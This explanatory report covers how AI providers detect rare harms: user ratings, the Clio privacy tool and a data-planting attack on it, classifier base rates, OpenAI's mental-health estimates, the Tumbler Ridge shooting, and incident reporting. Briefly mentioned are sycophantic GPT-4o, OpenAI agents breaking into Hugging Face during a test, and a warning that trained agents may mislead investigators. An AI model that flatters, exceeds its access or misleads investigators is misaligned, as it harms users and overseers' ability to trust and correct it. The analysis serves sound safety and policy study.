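For all three kinds of distortion, conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than the average for all rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues based this comparison on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

The ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, since someone who thinks Claude has exposed a conspiracy is grateful for it. They were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret, for example about a message they had sent.

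A provider that searches user complaints for harm may therefore find less of it than one that reads conversations at random. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a harmful distortion. If they give a thumbs up to 80% of all the conversations but to 90% of the harmful ones, then 2,000 conversations get a thumbs down, and only ten of these are harmful. The provider would find one harmful conversation in every 200 complaints, compared with one in every 100 conversations chosen at random. The percentages are invented, but the study did find that users rated harmful conversations more favorably than conversations overall.

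Ratings also influence how companies train their models, as they did with GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so it neither favoured such replies, as raw user ratings might have suggested, nor avoided them.

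The finding doesn't prove that users prefer to be disempowered, because they rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative reply that left the decision to them. A user may give a thumbs up to a well-written message without caring who made the decision behind it. These users may also have gotten what they wanted and might still approve a year later, but researchers would have to ask them again to find out.

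Among the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, and nobody has explained why. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared at once. People were also asking about riskier subjects, but the share rose within those subjects too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started to leave ratings. For instance, if newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will rate a conversation because its code failed, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

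### How well the summaries protect privacy

All of these methods require a company to run software over conversations that may include a diagnosis, a confession or an employer's plans. In Anthropic's own test, about 10% of raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries. The automated privacy check found no such details in the final cluster descriptions for 5,000 conversations.

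Annamalai and colleagues tested whether these protections would withstand a deliberate attack. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and wanted to learn the patient's disease from the published descriptions. With Qwen models, the attacker could confidently name the disease in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Claude models, which Clio uses, the most successful version of the attack found the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the age, sex and symptom alone.

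Larger samples gave more protection but did not stop the attack. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the disease in 2% of cases, without any errors. Clio's automated privacy check flagged none of 163 descriptions that had given away a disease. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or addresses.

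Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The attacker would not know in advance which weeks a study would cover or what it would ask, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large number of conversations. The company also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the descriptions it was about to publish. The team could not identify anyone, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project.

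The Imperial team worked from published results and did not try planting conversations, so its failure does not refute Annamalai and colleagues. They add that outside researchers, or people who know those researchers, could learn a study's design before it runs. However, their experiment always included the patient's conversation in the sample. If a real study sampled one conversation in 100, a 2% success rate would fall to 0.02% for any particular patient, even if the sample included all of the attacker's conversations. The danger to an average user therefore seems small at present, but it depends on how large and unpredictable the samples are, and the privacy check adds little protection.

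### A formal guarantee

Researchers at Google have proposed a version of Clio with a mathematical limit on what its output can reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use differential privacy, a standard which requires that adding or removing one conversation barely changes the chance of any result:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

Here *M* is the tool, *x* and *x*′ are two collections of conversations that differ by one conversation, and *E* is any set of possible outputs. *δ* is a very small allowance for exceptions, and *ε* sets the strength of the protection. If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is negligible, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's conversation as without it, so someone who reads the output can learn little about whether that conversation was included.

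Urania provides its privacy guarantee by adding random noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each. It skips any cluster whose noisy count is too low. For several conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list fixed beforehand. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts and writes the cluster's description using only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a language model following an instruction to leave out private details.

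Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. All of the attacker's confident answers in this test were correct against Clio, compared with between 15% and 51% against Urania with *ε* set to 25, depending on the models. That is a big improvement, but the formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, since it allows a single conversation to make an output 72 billion times as likely. With *ε* at 50, the attacker was right between 58% and 100% of the time. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz, is also an author of Urania, though the results are not especially favorable to it. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, so it is weaker for somebody who has discussed the same illness in 20 of them.

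### Why privacy protections can hide rare harms

Differential privacy limits how much any single conversation can affect the output. But a provider looking for a new harm may want one conversation to have a large effect, because that conversation may be the first sign of the harm.

Minimum cluster sizes cause a similar problem. If a fault harms a user in one of every 50,000 conversations, a sample of a million would contain about 20 cases, and a sample of 250,000, the size the outside researchers used, would contain about five. If the minimum were 50 conversations, neither sample could produce a published cluster about the fault. The provider would need 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 cases, and Clio would have to put all 50 in the same cluster.

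Clustering would probably not put 20 harmful conversations in a cluster of their own. The k-means algorithm assigns every conversation to a cluster, so the 20 might end up among 5,000 ordinary questions about medicines. The model that describes the cluster reads only 50 summaries chosen at random from it. There is about an 18% chance that these include any of the 20, and a single odd summary out of 50 is unlikely to affect the description. The harm would then go unnoticed even though no privacy rule had removed it.

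Noise makes small clusters unreliable even when they are large enough to publish. Suppose a tool adds noise to cluster sizes with *ε* set to 0.1 for that step, and skips every cluster with a noisy count below 50. It would skip a cluster of 60 conversations about 17% of the time, and publish a cluster of 20 about 3% of the time. Urania also uses a fixed list of keywords, so if the list has no word for a new harm, the description has to use older words that may not fit. Liu and colleagues offer ways to build the list from the conversations, but the private versions keep only words that occur often enough.

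In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested such protections on 3,000 artificial conversations, many of which contained planted email addresses and other identifying text. When the cluster summaries quoted from conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted text leaked some of it. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped all the measured leaks, but it also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Stopping the leaks is less impressive because the deletion rules included patterns written to match the planted text. The loss of 22 clusters is more informative, since a new harm would probably first appear in a small, unusual cluster.

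Privacy is much easier to protect when a provider is counting a harm that already has a name. Sharma and colleagues could report a rate of 0.076% across 1.5 million conversations without describing anybody, and that figure reveals almost nothing about any one conversation. To report an unfamiliar harm, a provider has to describe what happened, and when only a few people are involved, the description may identify them.

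Anthropic applies different rules to internal and published results. When its safety staff use Clio to look for misuse, they turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. For published results, the minimum sizes stay on, and Anthropic plans to raise them substantially after the Imperial College test. This is reasonable protection for users, but outside researchers will mostly see common patterns. If a rare harm does form a small cluster, only a few employees of Anthropic, whose product may be causing the harm, will be able to notice it.

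## How far can a flag for a rare harm be trusted, and when should it lead to action?

Once a provider's staff have identified a rare harm, they can run a classifier on every message to detect it. Because the harm is rare, the classifier may be accurate by most standards and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The provider can correct for these errors when estimating how common the harm is, but not when deciding whether to call the police about one user.

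### Why most flags for a rare condition are wrong

Suppose users send an assistant 10 million messages, and 1,000 of them show signs of a mental health crisis. A classifier with 99% recall (the share of real cases it flags) catches 990 of these and misses ten. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 messages, it adds about 10,000 false alarms. Only 990 of its roughly 11,000 flags are then correct, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) is about 9%, even though it classifies 99.9% of all messages correctly.

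The precision is low because of the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among all the messages. Here it is one in 10,000. If a crisis charity ran the same classifier on 10,000 messages from people seeking help, and 1,000 of those showed the signs, it would again catch 990 but would wrongly flag only nine. About 99% of the flags would then be real. The general formula is:

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

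Here *r* is the recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When the condition is rarer than the false alarms, most flags are wrong, even with perfect recall. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

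A provider can make the classifier stricter or have people check what it flags. The table compares these options for the same 10 million messages, using invented error rates.

| | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | 990 | 10 | 10,000 | 9% |
| **Stricter setting** (70% recall, 0.01% false-alarm rate) | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 41% |
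| **Original classifier, then reviewers who are right 95% of the time** | 940 | 60 | 500 | 65% |

Human review does best here, but at two minutes per message, reading 11,000 messages takes about 370 hours, or a day's work for 46 people. The 65% is also optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that reviewers do equally well on every message. The messages that a classifier gets wrong, such as dark jokes or scenes from a crime novel, are probably also the hardest for people to judge.

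Error rates for messages can't be applied directly to people. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm that week. In practice, false alarms would be less evenly spread. A nurse who asks about overdoses every day might trigger many, while most users would trigger none.

### How much data a trend needs

A provider may also want to know whether a problem is growing. Say that one conversation in 10,000 shows the condition in one month and 1.2 in 10,000 do a few months later. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a change in either direction when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each period is then approximately:

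*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. The provider would need about 4.3 million conversations per period, and would expect about 430 cases in the first period and about 516 in the second. With a tenth of the data it would expect 43 and 52, a difference that chance would often produce. Detecting a doubling takes only about 235,000 conversations per period, so a sample of the size that Anthropic gave its outside researchers could reveal one but would probably miss a rise of a fifth.

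This calculation assumes that every conversation is classified correctly. With the error rates from the first example, a 20% rise in real cases increases the number of flags by only 1.8%, because most flags are false alarms and their number hardly changes. The provider would then need about 44 million conversations per period. It would need even more if many of the cases came from the same people, since five conversations with one distressed user provide less information than five with different users.

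An increase in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.102% would add as many flags as the 20% rise in real cases. A popular television drama about suicide might cause that increase if viewers asked the assistant about the plot. Even with 44 million conversations, the provider could not tell from the number of flags which had happened, because a larger sample would only make it more certain that flags had increased.

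### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often three such conditions appeared in ChatGPT conversations. Each week, about 0.15% of active users (1,500 per million) had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% (700 per million) showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (1,500 per million) showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

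The shares of messages were smaller, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.01% for psychosis or mania, and 0.03% for emotional attachment. The 0.05% figure includes implicit as well as explicit indicators, a wider definition than the one behind the figure for users. The 0.01% figure is one message in 10,000, the base rate in the example above.

OpenAI called these percentages its best current estimates and warned that small differences in measurement can change them substantially. The post gives no precision or recall for the detection system and doesn't state whether the company corrected the percentages for errors. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the true share depends on the system's error rates. It would be 0.10% if half the flags were wrong and the system missed a quarter of the real cases, but 0.24% if 20% of the flags were wrong and it missed half of the real cases. Estimates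 of the number of affected users in a country have the same uncertainty if they are based on the published share.

Expert judgement is uncertain too. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if two people each rejected half the responses at random. These figures are about the quality of the models' replies and don't show how well clinicians can tell from a chat that a user is in danger. If clinicians disagreed as often about that, even an excellent classifier would appear to make many mistakes, because the provider would have no reliable answers to check it against.

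Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations chosen in advance. It would have to search about 10 million real messages at random to find 1,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. In automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong.

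OpenAI warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools will change. If it reported 0.20% next time, more users might be in distress, or the company might have widened its definition, improved its recall or attracted different users. OpenAI could separate some of these explanations by running the old and new methods on the same conversations and publishing both results.

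Comparing companies is harder still. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about 0.33% of Claude conversations, while OpenAI's figure is 0.15% of users. The difference doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off, because the two rates count different things and Sharma and colleagues' covers a wider range of problems.

### Estimating a rate and judging a person

A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can work back from the flags to the true number of cases. If *q* is the share of messages flagged, the corrected base rate is:

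*b* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the first example, the classifier flagged 10,989 of 10 million messages, or 0.10989%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1% and dividing by 0.989 gives 0.01%, or 1,000 messages, which is the true number. When a condition is rare, however, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes a large error in this estimate. If the actual rate were 0.105% and the provider still assumed 0.1%, it would estimate about 1,500 messages instead of 1,000.

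The provider would do better to have experts read a random sample of the flagged messages. If 90 out of 1,000 were real, the provider could be fairly confident that the full set of flags contained between about 790 and 1,180 real cases. Counting the cases the classifier missed is much harder. The ten missed messages are among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about a million messages to find one. Providers therefore usually have to estimate recall from test conversations, which may not resemble the real cases the classifier misses.

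None of these corrections shows which of the flagged people are in danger. A provider can know that 9% of its flags are real and still have no idea whether a particular user is among them. It has to decide whether acting on such odds does more good than harm. A simple rule is to act when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the flag is real, *B* is the harm that acting on a real flag would prevent, and *C* is the harm that acting on a false one would do. A precision of 9% means about ten false alarms for each real case, so acting is worthwhile only if *B* is more than ten times *C*.

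The answer depends on the action. Showing a helpline number to ten people who don't need it does almost no harm, so a provider can reasonably do this on a weak suspicion. Closing ten people's accounts by mistake is worse, though they can appeal. Sending the police to ten homes by mistake could frighten or injure people, and may leave them with a police record. The answer also depends on whether the action would work. A police visit prevents nothing if the officers find no grounds to act.

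OpenAI's process has several such levels, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Classifiers and other automated tools first look for possible violence. Trained staff then read the flagged messages in context, along with any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal against a ban.

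OpenAI may alert a parent when a teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress, but it shares only what the parent needs to keep the child safe. Telling a parent usually does less harm than telling the police, though it could do more if the parent is violent.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's decision about one flagged account is now the subject of dozens of lawsuits. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that, according to one of the lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". The company's reviewers considered whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police.

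Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of the safety staff had wanted to alert the police.

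On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account following the ban. O'Leary wrote that the company had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it had not caught her. On finding the second account, OpenAI gave it to the police. In September, a journalist who had read large parts of both accounts was still asking the company whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

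The ban stopped the user from using her first account, but it may also have made the danger harder to see, because it separated her later conversations from the history that had led human reviewers to consider calling the police. If OpenAI had linked the two accounts, a reviewer would have known that she had already come close to the threshold.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. By O'Leary's account, it had begun consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before her letter. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone planning violence never tells ChatGPT the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

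In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that B.C.'s premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman that month, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September. Their lawyers allege that the company's investigators judged the June 2025 conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the head of that team took no part in the decision and that public relations was not a factor.

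The B.C. government filed its own lawsuit in California on 21 September. It alleges that a single phone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is hard to test because the call would have come eight months before the attack, and it would have had to lead to something that lasted that long, such as treatment or the removal of weapons.

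OpenAI first argued that courts in B.C. should hear the cases, since the witnesses and records were there and the issues included the province's police, schools and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By November the company faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, and it asked the California judge to dismiss them all. It argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

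In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. By the commissioner's account, the company did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the documents. OpenAI is now challenging that order in the B.C. Supreme Court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

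OpenAI has had less success in California, where it tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that it had not given specific, compelling reasons to seal them. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited B.C. privacy law, but the judge noted that nobody in B.C. had asserted a privacy interest and that the province wanted the logs unsealed.

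In June 2025, before anyone had been hurt, OpenAI completed the first two of the five steps in detecting a harm. Its systems observed the conversations, and people at the company recognised a possible danger. The information then did not reach anyone who could act outside ChatGPT. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed this, because the conversations had already been flagged when OpenAI decided not to call the police.

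It is still hard to judge from this one case whether the threshold was wrong. We now know that the flagged threat was real, but the reviewers didn't know that at the time. To assess their rule fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 and how many of those users went on to hurt somebody. A rule that kept all such accounts from the police looks reckless if there were five of them, but is easier to defend if there were 50,000. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April post gives the number.

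### Should providers refer more people to the police?

One argument for referring more people to the police is that even a small chance of preventing several deaths can justify many unnecessary visits. The old criteria also appear to have been too strict. Somebody who tells an assistant exactly whom they will attack, how and when is almost certainly dangerous, but few people planning violence will be so explicit, so a rule that requires all three details has high precision but low recall.

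The police can also find out things that a provider can't. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 1% chance that a user will attack someone. The police check their records and find an earlier incident of a kind that is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people whom providers refer. The odds rise from 1 in 99 to 20 in 99, which is a probability of about 17%. Neither the chat nor the police record alone would have justified much concern. Providers therefore have good reason to refer people at a lower probability than they would need to take drastic action themselves, provided the police treat a referral as a reason to check and not as proof.

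But a small error rate produces many false reports when a product has 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of them are planning an attack this year, and that the provider reports all 50 to the police but also wrongly reports one user in 100,000. The police would receive 12,000 false reports and 50 real ones, so about one report in 240 would be real. Officers who had followed up 200 false reports might investigate the next one less carefully. A threshold therefore can't be chosen on the basis of the Tumbler Ridge account alone.

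Wider referral also means more surveillance, even of people who are never reported. In the example of 10 million messages, the company's staff would read about 10,000 private messages from people who were not in crisis to find 940 real cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* presents the case as a question of balancing public safety against surveillance by companies and governments. A provider with users in many countries would also have to decide which police forces to trust, since some governments treat criticism as a threat.

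Users who need help may stop asking for it if they think the police might read what they write. In OpenAI's figures, 1,500 in every million weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, far more than could plausibly be planning a mass shooting. If referring more users to the police deterred even a few percent of them from seeking help, it could affect more people than it protected. Whether this would be bad for them depends on what they did next, since some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead and others to nobody.

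A provider can reduce this risk by treating threats to others differently from signs of self-harm. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes an earlier OpenAI policy that did this. Reviewers could refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others to the police, while OpenAI offered safety resources to users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because some people are a danger both to themselves and to others, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was. Distressed users may also not know the distinction exists.

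One of the plaintiffs, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. California's courts have held that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten, and he argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. Whatever the courts decide, the comparison is weaker for automated flags than for human reviewers, because a classifier checks millions of strangers, most of them harmless, while a therapist meets a few dozen patients repeatedly and can ask questions before deciding. Trained staff who have read an account's history and think the threat is credible, as the plaintiffs allege happened here, are closer to the therapist's position, although they still can't question the user.

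Each company largely sets its own threshold for reporting. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that this leaves people who profit from the product in charge of safety. In February, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) used the case to argue for bringing chatbots under Canada's planned law on online harms. The B.C. government (2026) wants thresholds for reporting serious risks that apply to every AI company in Canada. A common rule would make it harder for a company to stay silent to protect its image. But if a company could be punished for failing to report and never for reporting too much, it would probably send the police every doubtful case.

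The effect of a lower threshold could be measured before it becomes law. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP. Such a review would show how many more referrals the new criteria produce. If the police then recorded what they found in each case, the company could calculate how many of the referrals had been justified.

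## What do a provider's records miss, and who else could see it?

If OpenAI refers more users to the police, it can count the referrals, but only the police will know what officers found. Evidence about harm from assistants is often split this way, with the provider holding the conversation and someone else holding the record of what happened afterward, if there is one.

### Five blind spots

Most harm happens after the conversation ends. Suppose an assistant gives a user wrong advice about a tax deduction in March, and the tax authority fines her in November. Even a perfect search of the provider's records would find only an ordinary tax question with a confident answer. The tax authority has a record of the fine, but only the user could connect it to the advice, and by November she may have forgotten where the advice came from.

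People who never used the assistant appear in the provider's records only as text, if at all. One of the Reddit posts collected for *Move Fast and Mend Things* came from someone who had watched a junior colleague paste more than 200 customers' records, including phone numbers and purchase histories, into a chatbot while fixing a database query. The chatbot's provider may have held all of this data, but it and the customers had no reason to contact each other.

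Many people also use more than one assistant. Suppose someone confides in three products for 40 minutes a day each, and each provider looks for signs of dependence only in people who chat for more than an hour a day. None of the three companies would notice that this person spends two hours a day with assistants. A user banned by one provider can also move to another that doesn't know about the ban. OpenAI failed to notice when the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account on its own service, so a different company would have had very little chance of recognizing the shooter.

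Business contracts create a fourth gap. Companies that send confidential material to a model often want a promise that the provider won't keep it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved business customers terms known as zero data retention. The provider can still run a classifier while it processes the text and keep a count of the flags. But it can't later search the conversations for a harm that nobody had identified at the time, because it no longer has them. If the customer kept a copy, it can search its own conversations, but not those of other customers.

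The last and widest gap in a provider's records comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. People can run these models on their own computers without the developer knowing.

### Models that nobody watches centrally

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that many organisations run open-weight models through a cloud company, which still receives and processes the usage data. Collecting this data becomes much harder when thousands of small firms and private individuals host the models on their own hardware.

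Local use can produce better evidence in some settings. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could store every prompt with the patient's record, and so see both the advice and the outcome. But it would see only its own patients, probably too few to reveal a rare fault, and no provider is pooling cases across hospitals.

OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o for all its users, but a developer who finds a similar fault in an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

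*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that AI agents make this more urgent. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were meant to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm (a malicious program that spreads between devices) that could change its strategy as it spread.

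The worm was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such things happen outside a laboratory, and it is hard to see who would know. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test last summer, other developers quickly identified similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed, presumably because they had records to check. There is no equivalent archive for agents on private computers.

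Matias and Zhang wrote the memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that this can't account for agents, and that rules should consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They also want incident reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, because the original developer often can't observe what happens. That would include companies that host open models or build agents from them. It would help less with individuals who run agents at home, especially people who intend harm, because the first report would probably have to come from a victim.

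The memo also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. If so, an agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence, though it may be the only account available when the agent is local.

### Connecting what different organisations know

No single organisation holds all the evidence, so Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect three kinds of information and link them.

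| Information | Examples | Usual source | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model integration and use** | Amount of use by industry or region | Companies that host models | Finding industries that depend heavily on one model |
| **Application use** | Share of requests about screening CVs, therapy or medicine | Companies that build applications | Deciding which uses a regulator should examine first |
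| **Impacts and incidents** | Incident reports, surveys of affected people, employment figures | Affected people, regulators and statistics offices | Finding out who was harmed and how badly |

In hiring, the first kind of data might show that hundreds of retailers rely on one model, and the second that their managers use it to rank CVs. Employment figures might then show that those retailers interview fewer women than similar firms. Together, these three facts would give a regulator a good reason to test the model, though none would be enough alone. They wouldn't prove that the model was at fault, because the retailers could differ from the other firms in some other way.

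The proposal borrows from other industries. The FDA, for example, combines population data on a drug's effects with the observations of individual doctors, and can then add a warning label or withdraw the drug. Drugs are easier to monitor because pharmacies record who received them. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has drawbacks. Users expect privacy, industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, and other people may learn how to misuse models from detailed reports of misuse.

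Governments have since done more about incidents than about the other two kinds of information. New York, California and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to report some incidents, although IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* argues that even that break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds. Arnold and Llerena (2026) draw a similar lesson in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and call for better information-sharing requirements. At the federal level, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of these laws or pledges requires a provider to tell a government how often people use its assistant to rank job applicants. Governments can still ask businesses directly, as the US Census Bureau does in a survey of AI use, but employers can't report chats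 they don't know about.

At workshops in April and May 2025, NIST asked practitioners what obstacles they faced. More than 200 people from companies, universities and federal agencies attended. The report by Rao and colleagues quotes participants anonymously and from notes, so it shows which obstacles they raised but not how common each one is.

Many of the complaints were about information not being shared. A model's developer learns how a customer's product is used only if the customer monitors this and tells the developer. The customer may not be allowed to, because its logs contain personal data that it can't share without consent, or because it has promised its own clients confidentiality. People who want to report a problem may also not know where to report it. One participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw.

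Incentives were the other main theme. Participants described a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and said that customers who haven't asked for monitoring won't pay extra for it. A company that publishes an embarrassing figure also takes a risk that competitors avoid by publishing nothing. Bureaucracy can hold back even willing researchers. One participant complained that field studies could wait months for approval, even when they were exempt from the rules on human-subjects research.

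Participants also worried about the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Providers have enormous quantities of conversation logs, so it is tempting to study the harms that appear in them and neglect those that don't, such as the tax fine in November.

### What outsiders can establish

Social media can reveal that a kind of harm exists, often very early. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, researchers mostly based at Google collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model selected about 575,000 that described harm from AI or serious distress about it, and summarised each one. It then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged duplicates and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers did not give it an existing list of harms.

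They then compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a well-known expert classification. Reddit users' complaints fully covered 13 of its 24 risks and partly covered eight. The three risks absent from the complaints were abstract, such as the concentration of power. The posts also described harms that the repository lacked, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, extra work for staff when managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

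About 8,500 posts were about that grief. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The surges were visible within days. OpenAI's logs would have shown the same users complaining to the new model or leaving, but a provider that saw only lower use might have thought those users had lost interest.

The study can't show how common these harms are, because the researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm, and because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the writer, so most affected people who never used an assistant are still missing. Some did post, such as job applicants who had faced automated interviews.

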